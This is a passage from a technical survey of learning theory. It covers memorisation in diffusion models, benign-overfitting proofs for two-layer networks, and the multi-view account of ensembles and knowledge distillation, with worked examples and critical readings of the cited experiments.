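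At low noise levels, the noisy training set is a collection of n small separate clouds, while the true distribution is usually spread out. A network close to the score of one cannot be close to the score of the other unless the clouds cover the true distribution. Farghly and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that holds for any network architecture. If the training and test losses are both below certain constants, then

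n ≥ (8√d · s)^(−d′/2),

where s is the lowest noise level in training (its standard deviation) and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far below d. This is the version for a loss that weights all noise levels equally. The theorem also requires d and the duration of the noising process to be large enough, and s to be small enough.

With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 images, and an intrinsic dimension of 30, for example, stopping the noising at time 10⁻⁷ gives s ≈ 0.00045, and the bound requires about 35 billion examples. With no lower cut-off, no finite number is enough. Farghly and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting will not occur in most practical settings, where they say the cut-off is often 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. But at 10⁻⁵, 8√d · s is about 2 for these images, so this version of the bound falls below one example and does not rule out benign overfitting. For images of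 this size, their conclusion therefore depends mainly on their experiments.

In those experiments, image-generating networks of increasing size were trained to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The smallest networks produced poor images, medium-sized ones generalised, and the largest reproduced training images. Test error fell and then rose with size, without the second fall that regression models often show once they have many more weights than training examples.

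In linear regression with more dimensions than examples, many solutions fit the data, and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on directions absent from the training inputs. But in the linear diffusion model at a single noise level, the solution is unique once the network has at least d hidden units. For Gaussian data, the true score in any direction is −x divided by the variance of the noisy data in that direction. If the data have variance 1 and the added noise has variance 0.01, the correct slope is −0.99. In a direction that the training examples do not span, the noisy training data vary only because of the added noise, so the model learns a slope of −100. This error grows without limit as the noise level falls.

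Two common practices limit this error. The first is training one network for all noise levels. In the linear model, an extreme form of this, where the network ignores the noise level, is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty at low noise. In image experiments, such a network's test error at the lowest noise level first fell and then rose as the range of training noise levels widened. The second practice is early stopping. With the best stopping time, test error no longer grew with network size.

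## Benign overfitting in two-layer networks

The trained weights of a two-layer network have no explicit formula, so a proof of benign overfitting has to follow them through training. Frei and colleagues did this for a fully connected network. At about the same time, *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did it for a convolutional network whose training labels were all correct. A year later, Kou and colleagues added wrong labels to the convolutional case.

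### Three settings side by side

All three settings use the logistic loss, full-batch gradient descent from small random weights, and frozen output weights. The dimension conditions below omit constant and logarithmic factors, and σ² is the variance of each noise coordinate.

| | Frei and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Clusters, x = yμ + z, with σ about 1 | Signal and noise in separate patches, noise orthogonal to μ | Signal and noise in separate patches |
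| Activation | Smoothed leaky ReLU | ReLU raised to a power q above 2 | ReLU |
| Frozen output weights | ±1/√m | ±1/m | ±1/m |
| Wrong labels | A small share, which an adversary may choose | None | Random flips with small probability p |
| Required dimension d | n² and n‖μ‖² | m⁴n⁴ when q = 3 | n² and n‖μ‖²/σ² |
| Result for new inputs | Upper bound on the error | Upper and lower bounds on the loss | Upper and lower bounds on the error |

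Cao and colleagues' setting has no wrong labels, so a network can fit the whole training set just by learning μ. Frei and colleagues point out that overfitting to wrong labels is therefore impossible there. Cao and colleagues' theorem distinguishes reaching a low training loss by learning the signal, which also works on new inputs, from reaching it by memorising the noise in each training input, which does not. Benign overfitting in the strict sense, with wrong labels in the training set, appears only in the other two settings.

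None of the three proofs relies on the lazy regime. In Frei and colleagues' setting, the first training step moves the weights, relative to their initial norm, by at least a constant times ‖μ‖.

### Deriving the threshold

Kou and colleagues prove that if n‖μ‖⁴ is larger than σ⁴d by a big enough constant factor, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)) for some constant C. If it is smaller by a big enough factor, the test error is at least p + 0.1. They flip test labels too, so p is the lowest possible error.

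A simple linear classifier shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose the inputs are clusters, x = yμ + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise. The class-mean classifier averages the training inputs after multiplying each by its label,

ŵ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n,

and predicts the sign of ⟨ŵ, x⟩. It is a reasonable stand-in for the networks, because in both proofs with wrong labels the factors gᵢ that scale the examples' gradients stay within a constant ratio of one another. Training therefore adds up all the inputs with comparable weights.

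The average ŵ equals μ plus the average of n noise vectors, which has length about σ√(d/n). On a new example, the output multiplied by the correct label has mean ‖μ‖². The new example's noise adds a random term with standard deviation σ‖ŵ‖. The test error is therefore about

Φ(−‖μ‖² / (σ√(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n))),

where Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below −t. If σ²d/n is much larger than ‖μ‖², the fraction inside Φ is close to the square root of n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). The error is then small when n‖μ‖⁴ is well above σ⁴d, and it approaches one half when n‖μ‖⁴ is well below.

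The table compares two signal lengths for n = 50, d = 10,000 and σ = 1. Its lower half gives the classifier's output on a training example with a flipped label, multiplied by that wrong label, so a positive total means the classifier has fitted the wrong label.

| | ‖μ‖ = 6 | ‖μ‖ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New example: signal term | 36 | 4 |
| New example: typical size of the random term | 15.4 | 14.3 |
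| **Test error** | **1%** | **39%** |
| Flipped example: its own squared length, divided by n | 201 | 200 |
| Flipped example: signal from the other 49 examples | −35 | −4 |
| Flipped example: typical interference from noise | ±15 | ±14 |
| **Flipped example: total** | **about 165** | **about 196** |

The classifier fits the flipped label easily in both columns because ŵ includes the training example's own noise, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, and that noise has a squared length of about 10,000. The test error depends on the length of the signal, so we can't infer it from the fact that the classifier fits the wrong label.

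Wrong labels also weaken the signal in ŵ. If 5 of the 50 labels are flipped, ŵ contains 0.8μ instead of μ. With ‖μ‖ = 6, this raises the error against the true labels from 1% to 2.7%.

The calculation gives two conditions for benign overfitting. The example's own noise outweighs the signal of the others if σ²d is above n‖μ‖², and the classifier predicts well if n‖μ‖⁴ is above σ⁴d. Together they require

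(d/n)^(1/4) < ‖μ‖/σ < (d/n)^(1/2),

which in the example means a signal length between 3.8 and 14. The upper limit corresponds to the condition on n‖μ‖² in the theorems of Frei and colleagues and of Kou and colleagues. For signals above it, the class-mean classifier no longer fits flipped labels, though it still predicts well.

Both theorems also require d to be at least of order n². Combined with the lower limit, this means that ‖μ‖/σ must be at least of order n^(1/4). The theorems therefore apply to a sequence of tasks whose dimension and signal grow with the training set. They do not cover collecting more data for one fixed task, the limit in which Mallinar and colleagues found that networks typically overfit in a tempered way.

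Within this regime, Frei and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)) on the excess error. This matches an earlier lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen on the error of any classifier for Gaussian clusters, up to constant factors, including one in the exponent. Interpolating the wrong labels therefore adds little error compared with the best possible method.

### Splitting each weight vector into signal and noise

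To extend the argument to a network, Cao and colleagues split the weights of each hidden unit r into three parts:

w_r = w_r(0) ± γ_r μ/‖μ‖² + ρ_{r,1} ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρ_{r,n} ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖².

Here w_r(0) is the starting value, and the sign before γ_r is that of the unit's output weight. The split is exact because the signal and noise are in separate patches and every gradient is a combination of μ and the training noise vectors. The coefficient γ_r measures how much of the signal the unit has learned, and ρ_{r,i} measures how much it has memorised the noise of example i. When no labels are wrong, γ_r never decreases, and each ρ_{r,i} moves in only one direction. Cao and colleagues note that the inner products ⟨w_r, ξᵢ⟩, which earlier proofs tracked, are not monotone in this way.

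With an activation of ReLU(z)^q, a unit learns faster the more strongly it already responds, since the slope of the activation is proportional to z^(q−1). The response z therefore grows at a rate A·z^(q−1). It stays small for a time proportional to 1/(A·z₀^(q−2)), where z₀ is its starting value, and then rises very quickly.

- For the signal, A is proportional to ‖μ‖², and the starting response is about σ₀‖μ‖, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The signal takes off after a time of about 1/(σ₀^(q−2)‖μ‖^q).
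- For the noise of one example, A is proportional to σ²d/n, because each noise vector appears in only one of the n examples. The starting response is about σ₀σ√d, and the noise takes off after about n/(σ₀^(q−2)(σ√d)^q).

The signal part grows rapidly first if n·SNR^q is above 1, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is the signal-to-noise ratio. Whichever part grows first fits the training labels, after which the gradients shrink and the other part stays near its starting size. Cao and colleagues prove that above this threshold, a network trained to a loss of ε has a test loss of at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Below it, the test loss stays at a constant level however small the training loss becomes.

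An ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for every active unit, however strongly it responds, so neither part's growth can accelerate ahead of the other's. Kou and colleagues show that γ_r and the sum of the unit's positive noise coefficients grow in a fixed proportion, of order ‖μ‖²/(σ²d), throughout training. Examples with flipped labels push γ_r down, but the gradients stay balanced across examples, as in Frei and colleagues' proof, so the correctly labelled majority keeps γ_r rising.

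By the time the network has fitted every example, each unit's positive noise coefficients add up to about n, so γ_r is about n‖μ‖²/(σ²d). On a new input, the memorised noise vectors contribute n terms of size about 1/√d with random signs, which add up to about √(n/d). The signal is larger if

n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) > √(n/d), or equivalently n‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴d,

the same threshold as for the class-mean classifier.

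Kou and colleagues also prove, by a separate argument, that a network below the threshold fails. The noise patch is independent of the label. If it contributes more to the output than the signal ever can, the network gives the same prediction for both labels and is wrong half the time. To show that this happens often, they construct a fixed vector v no longer than 0.06σ. For every noise vector ξ, at least one of ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v has a contribution that outweighs the signal. Shifting the noise by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03, so the four cases have similar probabilities, each at least 0.22. The network is therefore wrong on at least 11% of new inputs, judged against the true labels. This is far below the 39% in the worked example because the bound has to hold right up to the threshold.

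### The threshold depends on the activation

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse the squared ReLU, which lies between the two cases. They prove that when the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 1/√n, ordinary gradient descent fits the training set but has a test error of at least 24%. The table applies all three boundaries to the worked example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

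| Activation | Boundary | Signal length at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | n‖μ‖⁴ = σ⁴d | 3.8 |
| Squared ReLU | n·SNR² = 1 | 14 |
| Cubed ReLU | n·SNR³ = 1 | 27 |

At a signal length of 6, the theory predicts that a ReLU network does well and a squared-ReLU network fails on the same kind of data. With a squared ReLU, the noise part fits the labels before the signal part has grown, whereas with a plain ReLU the signal part always gets its fixed share. Whether overfitting is harmful therefore depends on the activation function as well as the data. The figure for the cubed ReLU is an extrapolation, since Cao and colleagues' proof requires a dimension much larger than 10,000.

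### What the proofs cost in dimension

For q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d to be of order m⁴n⁴. With 50 examples and ten filters of each sign, that is about 62 billion dimensions before constants and logarithms. A larger q lowers the requirement only to m²n⁴, while a q closer to 2 raises it steeply, to m⁸n⁶ at q = 2.5. Their proof follows only the fastest-growing filter and works only if that filter outgrows the others, so filters with different starting weights must grow at different speeds. With a plain ReLU they all grow at the same speed, so Kou and colleagues track every filter, which reduces the requirement to about n² and removes the polynomial dependence on the width.

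The requirement can also be higher for harder tasks. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, a 2024 proof for data with an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, which no linear classifier can separate, requires d of order n⁵.

Karhadkar and colleagues need d to grow only in proportion to n, for clustered data and a leaky ReLU network. They combine the singular-value bounds described earlier with an argument about the size of the weights. They scale the inputs to length about 1, with the signal making up a share s of the squared length, and flip k of the n training labels. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once an example is fitted with a margin of at least 1, so training stops after finitely many steps.

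At that point, the norm of the network's weights is within a constant factor of the norm of the smallest linear classifier that fits every example with the same margin. There are two ways to build such a classifier:

- It can memorise the noise of all n examples, which gives a squared norm of about n.
- It can learn the signal and memorise only the k flipped examples, which gives a squared norm of about 1/s + k.

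If k is a small fraction of n and the signal strength s is at least a constant times 1/k, learning the signal takes much smaller weights than memorising everything, so a network whose weights are nearly as small as possible must have learned the signal. Its test error, measured against the true labels, is then at most exp(−Cα²d/k), where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs. If s is below a constant times α³/d, the network still fits every label, but its test error is at least 1/8. The theorems don't cover signal strengths between these two thresholds.

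The lower dimension requires a stronger signal. The benign result needs s at least of order 1/k, and k must be smaller than n, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio must be at least of order 1/n. Frei and colleagues require it to be at most of order 1/n. Up to constants, the two theorems therefore cover different signal strengths. In the worked example, Karhadkar and colleagues' result begins at a signal length of about 14, where the class-mean classifier stops fitting flipped labels and only continued training can fit them.

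The share of flipped labels must also be below a constant times α², and α² is only 0.01 when α = 0.1. The theorem does not cover an ordinary ReLU, where α = 0. The output weights stay frozen, as in the other proofs.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, report a much weaker requirement, in which d need only grow logarithmically with the sample size and the width. They study regression in the lazy regime, with inputs uniform on a sphere and a target function that need only be bounded. With a million hidden units and a 5% chance of failure, their condition linking d to the width requires about 300 dimensions. The proof compares the trained network with an imaginary one that has the same starting weights but trains on the whole distribution instead of a sample. The imaginary network approaches the target by some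 time T, and the real network stays close to the imaginary one until then.

A direct calculation seems to conflict with the claim that the real network also fits its noisy training labels by time T. Park and colleagues state that the training error falls at least as fast as e^(−t/(4d)), whatever the labels. But their loss is an average over n examples, so the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks at a rate of 2/n times the eigenvalue, and the average eigenvalue is about a half. For some sets of labels, the squared error therefore can't fall faster than about e^(−2t/n), which is slower than the stated rate once n exceeds 8d. Random label noise has a component along every eigenvector. Unless a further step resolves the conflict, the theorem is weak evidence that a logarithmic dimension is enough.

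The conclusion may still be true. Mallinar and colleagues' approximation gives an excess error of about σ²/d for the kernel of such a network when d is fixed. This error would vanish, though very slowly, if d grew with the logarithm of n.

### When memorised noise helps

In all the results so far, memorising the noise in an input is at best harmless. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, argue that this conflicts with experience, because large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting that the theory predicts for noisy inputs. They also cite experiments by Feldman and Zhang (2020) in which networks needed to memorise unusual training examples to reach the best accuracy. Xu and Chen trace the conflict to the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every class.

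They keep the two-patch model and the ReLU network but allow several classes, each with its own signal vector. The noise in class k is A_kζ, where ζ has independent coordinates of variance 1 and the matrix A_k gives each class its own noise covariance. All the labels are correct.

During training, the units for class k take in the noise vectors of that class's n_k examples. When a new example from class k arrives, its noise produces a response of typical size √n_k·‖A_kᵀA_k‖ in those units, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the units for another class j, the typical size is √n_j·‖A_kᵀA_j‖. The squared ratio of the two is the noise correlation ratio,

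Γ = n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖²).

If all classes have the same noise and the same number of examples, Γ is 1 and the noise carries no information about the class. If each class's noise instead fills 1,000 directions and shares only 10 of them with any other class, Γ is 100, and a new example's noise produces a response ten times larger in the units of its own class than in those of another. The ReLU matters because it discards negative responses. A linear classifier would add them to the positive ones, and the sign of the total would be random.

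An example is atypical at level L if its noise produces a response in the units of its own class at least of order L times the typical size. The theorem bounds the error on these examples by a sum of terms exp(−cL²Γ), one for each other class, where c is a constant. The network can therefore classify them correctly even with almost no signal. Overfitting is harmful only if both the signal and Γ are too weak. With equal isotropic noise in every class, the signal part of the theorem reduces to the threshold of Kou and colleagues, so the new result extends theirs.

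The theorem classes a test example as "atypical" by how strongly the trained network responds to it, so it does not cover an unusual example whose noise resembles nothing in the training set. Xu and Chen reply that other work also defines such examples by reference to a trained model. Their result concerns correctly labelled examples with unusual inputs, and it gives no reason to think that fitting wrong labels helps. The conditions also remain demanding. With isotropic noise, the dimension must again be of order n², and the width must be more than ten times the number of examples.

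The bound becomes weaker as other classes grow. If class j has four times as many examples, the exponent for that class falls to a quarter. Xu and Chen connect this with an earlier finding that discarding examples from the majority group can lower the error on a minority. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a weaker bound does not prove that the error rises.

Xu and Chen tested the theory on artificial data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class. When Γ was high, accuracy was close to the best possible even when the signal was almost zero. More training data improved accuracy when the network relied on the signal, but made little difference when it relied on the noise. The second result matches the formula for Γ, in which equal class sizes cancel.

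They also estimated the matrix products on real images, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and found that the noise correlation ratios are large. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they scored each training image by how much the squared norm of its class's covariance matrix falls when the image is removed. The highest-scoring images were scrawled digits and hard-to-classify objects. They then removed a share of the images with the highest or the lowest scores and trained the standard image networks LeNet and ResNet-18 on the rest. Accuracy fell significantly more when they removed the high-scoring images.

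The result of the removal test fits the theory, but it would also fit any account in which a network learns more from unusual images than from typical ones. The covariances of real images also do not separate noise from signal. Different digits have different shapes, so their pixels vary in different directions, and a person would use much of this variation to recognise the digit. A stronger test would change the overlap between the classes' noise and nothing else, which Xu and Chen did only with artificial data.

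### Adding label noise during training

Huang and colleagues try to avoid harmful overfitting by changing the training rule instead of the data. Their method, label-noise gradient descent, flips each training label with a small probability at every step, independently of earlier steps, and otherwise trains as usual. They study data whose original labels are all correct and whose signal-to-noise ratio is below about 1/√n, where ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 24%.

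Training begins the same way under both rules. The responses to the signal and to the noise both grow exponentially, but the response to the noise grows faster. Under ordinary gradient descent, the response to the noise fits all the labels, the gradients vanish, and the response to the signal stays near its starting size.

Random label flips prevent this. Once the network fits an example well, a step with the correct label barely changes the weights, but a step with the flipped label produces a large gradient that undoes some of the memorisation. Huang and colleagues prove that the noise coefficients then fluctuate around a constant level, while the signal coefficients keep growing until they determine the prediction on new inputs. The test error falls to at most 2exp(−Cd/n²).

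In this case the training loss stays at a constant level, so the network never interpolates. The method therefore avoids harmful overfitting without making overfitting benign. Huang and colleagues estimate that it also takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps, which is between five and six times as many in the worked example with a signal length of 6.

The bound on the test error is useful only if d is well above n², but the effect appears in much lower dimensions. In a simulation with 200 examples and 2,000 dimensions, a twentieth of n², ordinary gradient descent reduced the training loss to near zero but predicted poorly. With a flip probability of 0.1, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while the test accuracy rose steadily.

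Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Label-noise gradient descent gave better test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, and its advantage grew with the amount of added noise. This agrees with the theorem's prediction about when flipping labels should help, but the reason may differ, because the weights of a 16-layer network do not split into signal and noise parts as they do in the proof.

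## Knowledge distillation and the multi-view data model

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match the class probabilities that a teacher gives for each training input, instead of the original labels. The teacher is either a single network or an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. The teacher's probabilities are called soft labels, and the original one-class labels are called hard labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed in 2015 that a single network trained this way can retain much of an ensemble's accuracy, and engineers now use the method widely to compress large models. Distillation also works when the student is no smaller than the teacher, which is harder to explain.

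### A puzzle about ensembles

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. The table gives test accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In self-distillation, the teacher is one network with the same architecture as the student. The last row is for kernel models, which are linearised versions of a network.

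| Model | Single | Ensemble of ten | Sum of several, trained as one model | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Kernel of ResNet-10-4 | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

Each network reached about 100% training accuracy, and the ten copies of ResNet-28-2 had almost the same test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The ensemble's 4.75-point gain therefore does not come from making up for a few failed runs. Extra size does not explain it either, because ten copies trained jointly as one large model did worse than a single copy.

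A student with the same architecture, trained on the ensemble's soft labels, recovered 56% of the gain. A single ResNet-28-2 can therefore represent a better solution than the one it learns from hard labels, although both fit the training set perfectly. This result leaves open what information the soft labels contain that the hard labels lack.

### Kernel models and Gaussian data

Kernel models also gain from ensembling, but for a different reason. Random starting weights fix each model's features, so ten models have ten sets of features. Training the sum of the models adjusts the weights on all ten sets together, and this gave even better accuracy than the ensemble. A single student has only its own set, so it cannot copy the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, distillation left all four kernel models slightly worse than the best single one. Self-distillation gave mixed results on CIFAR-10, raising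 one kernel model from 68.32% to 70.61% and lowering another from 69.15% to 66.09%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that an explanation has to involve feature learning, which the lazy regime excludes.

They also tested artificial ten-class data, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians and labels generated by a hidden linear, fully connected, convolutional or residual network. Across dozens of combinations, with and without 10% label noise, the ensemble barely improved on the best single network. In one typical case, the best single network had 80.3% accuracy and the ensemble had 79.6%.

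This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1 point, so the best of ten runs should be about 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average, and an ensemble that matches it improves on a typical network by about that much. This is still a small gain at an error rate of 20% to 40%, whereas the ensemble of ResNet-28-2 networks removed a fifth of all errors on CIFAR-100. The result matters for the choice of setting because index models and Gaussian cluster models are among the standard data models in generalisation theory, and a theorist who assumes such data may rule out the effect in advance.

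### Two classes with two features each

Allen-Zhu and Li propose that real images have a structure that Gaussian data lack. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows, and most photographs of cars show several of these. They call such data multi-view and illustrate it with two classes, where features v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1, and v₃ and v₄ to class 2.

- In 80% of the images, both features of the correct class appear with strength 1.
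- In 10%, only the first feature of the correct class appears, and in the other 10% only the second.
- Every image also contains one feature of the wrong class, with strength 0.1. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes.

A network trained on hard labels quickly learns one feature per class, say v₁ and v₃. This is enough to classify 90% of the training images, which are all those with both features of their class and half of the rest. Images classified with a wide margin barely affect the gradient, so only the remaining 10% still have much effect on training. These are too few for the network to learn v₂ and v₄, so it memorises them by their noise. Training accuracy is then 100% and test accuracy about 90%.

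Another random start may lead to v₂ or v₄ instead, each with probability one half. An ensemble of several networks therefore covers all four features. On an image that shows only v₂, about half the networks give class 1 a score of 1 and the others give it 0, so its average score is 0.5. The wrong class averages only about 0.05, so the ensemble classifies the image correctly.

Distillation works through the faint features. Take an image of class 1 that shows v₁, v₂ and a trace of v₄:

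| Model | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned v₁ and v₃ | 1 | 0 |
| Network that learned v₁ and v₄ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 0.05 |

Doubling the scores gives (2, 0.1) for the ensemble, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's example, and (2, 0) for the network in the first row. With a hard label, the student only needs to score class 1 highest, which it already does. To match the soft label, it must also raise the score for class 2 whenever v₄ appears, so it has to learn v₄. It therefore learns what a cat looks like partly from pictures of cars. Half of all class 1 images contain a trace of v₄, so there is plenty of training data.

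The signal is small, and its size depends on how the scores become probabilities. The softmax function makes each class's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Scores of (2, 0.1) give class 2 a probability of 13.0%, and scores of (2, 0) give 11.9%. If training makes the scores ten times larger, both probabilities fall below one in a hundred million and the difference is negligible. Engineers therefore divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax.

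### The formal model and its theorem

The full data model resembles the signal-noise models of benign overfitting and has k classes, where k is large. An input consists of k² patches, each a vector whose dimension d is a large power of k. Each class has two feature vectors, and all 2k feature vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. Each feature that an input contains occupies a fixed number of patches.

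- A share 1 − μ of the inputs are multi-view. Both features of the correct class have a total strength of at least 1. Any other feature appears with a small probability, at most k^(−0.8), and has a strength of at most 0.4.
- A share μ are single-view. One feature of the correct class has a strength of at least 1, and the other has a much smaller strength ρ. Features of other classes are also faint, with a strength that shrinks as k grows.
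- Every patch also contains Gaussian noise and a trace, at most k^(−1.5), of every feature.

The training set has N = k^1.2/μ examples, all with correct labels. The network has two layers, and its score for class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p φ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩),

where r runs over the hidden units of class i and p over the patches. The activation φ is a smoothed ReLU, which grows as z⁴ for small positive z and is a straight line after that. The first-layer weights start as Gaussians with variance 1/k, and training uses full-batch gradient descent.

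One purpose of the smoothing in the proof is to make the network ignore the traces of features in the background. With 100 classes, these traces can add up to 10 over the 10,000 patches, compared with a signal of 1, so a linear classifier would fail. The smoothing raises each trace to the fourth power, which makes their total negligible.

Small differences in the starting weights determine which feature the network learns. As in Cao and colleagues' proof of benign overfitting, a unit that already responds to a feature learns it faster. The time until its response takes off is proportional to 1/z₀², where z₀ is its starting response, so a 20% larger z₀ makes it take off about 30% sooner. By the time the slower feature would have taken off, the network already classifies most of the class correctly and the gradients have shrunk. Allen-Zhu and Li call the set of features learned first the lottery-winning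 set.

They prove that all the models below fit the training set perfectly, with these test errors:

| Model | Test error | Features learned |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | One per class |
| Ensemble | At most 0.01μ | Both |
| Student distilled from the ensemble | At most 0.01μ | Both |
| Self-distilled student | At most 0.26μ | Both for about half the classes |

The detailed versions of the theorem tighten the error bound for the ensemble and its student to 0.001μ. A single network fails on the half of single-view inputs that show only the feature it missed. In self-distillation, the student first trains on hard labels and then learns from a teacher with an independent random start. The student gains nothing on the half of the classes where both networks learned the same feature, but it ends up with both features for the other half, so its overall error falls from μ/2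 to μ/4. The self-distillation result also assumes that the two features of a class have nearly equal strength.

The ensemble needs few members to cover both features. If each of ten networks independently learns one of two equally likely features for a given class, the chance that all ten learn the same one is 1 in 512. With 100 classes, the ensemble would miss a feature in about 0.2 classes on average.

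In the theorem, ensembling removes at least 98% of a network's errors and self-distillation about half, but the measured figures for ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100 were 20% and 7%. Missing views could therefore explain only a minority of the errors, unless real networks learn views in a less clear-cut way than the model assumes. The parameters in the main text are also extreme. The weak feature in single-view data has strength ρ = k^(−0.01), which is 0.955 for 100 classes, so the "missing" feature would be almost as strong as the other. For ρ to fall to 0.1, k would have to be 10^100. The formal statements allow a wider range of parameters, but the theorem still concerns the limit of very many classes.

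*Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) uses the multi-view data model outside distillation, to analyse a three-layer convolutional network that learns from partly labelled data.

### Do real images have several views?

To test the hypothesis, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of a trained ResNet and used their output as a new input with many channels. They then trained the later layers from scratch on either all the channels or a fraction of them. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-28-4 split after the first block reached 79.10% accuracy with all 64 channels and 76.88% with only eight. Ensembles of eight such networks reached 82.64% and 82.24%, respectively. In a narrower network split after the second block, using a fraction of the channels reduced accuracy by 6.9 percentage points for single networks and 1.4 points for the ensemble.

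This shows that the channels are redundant, and that networks with different channels make errors that partly cancel. Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence of multiple views, but it does not establish the theory's more specific claims. Each small group of channels may carry a blurred version of every feature instead of a complete view. The experiment also does not show that a network trained on all the channels leaves some useful features unlearned. Averaging the channels in groups of eight had a larger effect in the same narrow network, where the ensemble's accuracy fell from 79.63% to 72.90%.

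The second test is closer to the theory. If students distilled from the same ensemble have each learned all the views, ensembling them should improve accuracy less than ensembling the original networks. Ten ResNet-28-2 students averaged 78.94% accuracy and their ensemble reached 80.35%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.75 for the original networks.

*A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) tested the multi-view hypothesis by intervention. In codistillation, several networks train at the same time and learn from one another's outputs. When the experimenters kept the first block frozen to preserve a multi-view structure, adding more networks consistently improved performance. Providing that structure only at the start of training was probably not enough. The results support the claim that multiple views make codistillation useful, although the experimenters had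 to impose the multi-view structure themselves.

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) argued against the hypothesis in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. They reasoned that a student which adds its own features to its teacher's should be a better teacher. They repeated self-distillation for three rounds on CIFAR-10. In one setting, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then 95.58% and 95.62%. Most other settings fluctuated in the same way, though two rose in every round, both from 97.15% to about 97.4%.

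The test is weaker than it looks because the predicted second-round gain is about as large as the variation between runs. In the formal model, the error falls from μ/2 to μ/4 and then to μ/8, so each round should bring half the gain of the one before. The first round gained 0.23 points, so the theory predicts about 0.11 points for the second, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 to 0.15. Accuracy actually fell in the second round, which still counts somewhat against the theory.

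Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss less. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this, but on SVHN both of their sharpness measures went up even though the student improved on its teacher, from 95.23% to 95.94%.

*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the idea that distilled students learn more views. It compared 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 labels with 20 distilled from a much larger ResNet-152. To find common features, Kang and Kim took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer and matched them across networks. An average image activated 71 features in the ordinary networks, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation prunes features specific to a few images, which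 seems to contradict the idea that students learn more views.

These figures are inconclusive, however, because they count a feature if any of the 20 networks uses it. Each network has only 50 directions, so the 71 features must come from more than one network. If ordinary networks each learn a different subset of the views, while students of similar teachers learn much the same ones, the combined count could be higher for the ordinary networks even if each one learned fewer features. Counting features within each network would distinguish between the two explanations.

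Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested a simpler rival theory, that soft labels help only because they are soft. Label smoothing softens labels without a teacher by moving a little probability from the correct class equally to all the others. On CIFAR-100, a student trained on hard labels with a tenth of the data reached 35.36% accuracy. Label smoothing raised this by 0.38 percentage points, and distillation raised it by 25.46. With all the data, the gains were 0.47 and 2.12 points. Softness alone therefore does not explain distillation. Students gained less when trained on the teacher's predicted class instead of its probabilities, which suggests that the probabilities of the wrong classes matter.

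The very large gain with little data has a more ordinary explanation, though, since the teacher had trained on all the data and the student on a tenth of it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the student sees the same examples as its teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that distilled image models represented inputs much as their teachers did, but that distilled language models were often less similar to their teachers than students trained on labels were. Even if the multi-view account is right for images, it may not extend to text.

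### Linear students and kernel regression

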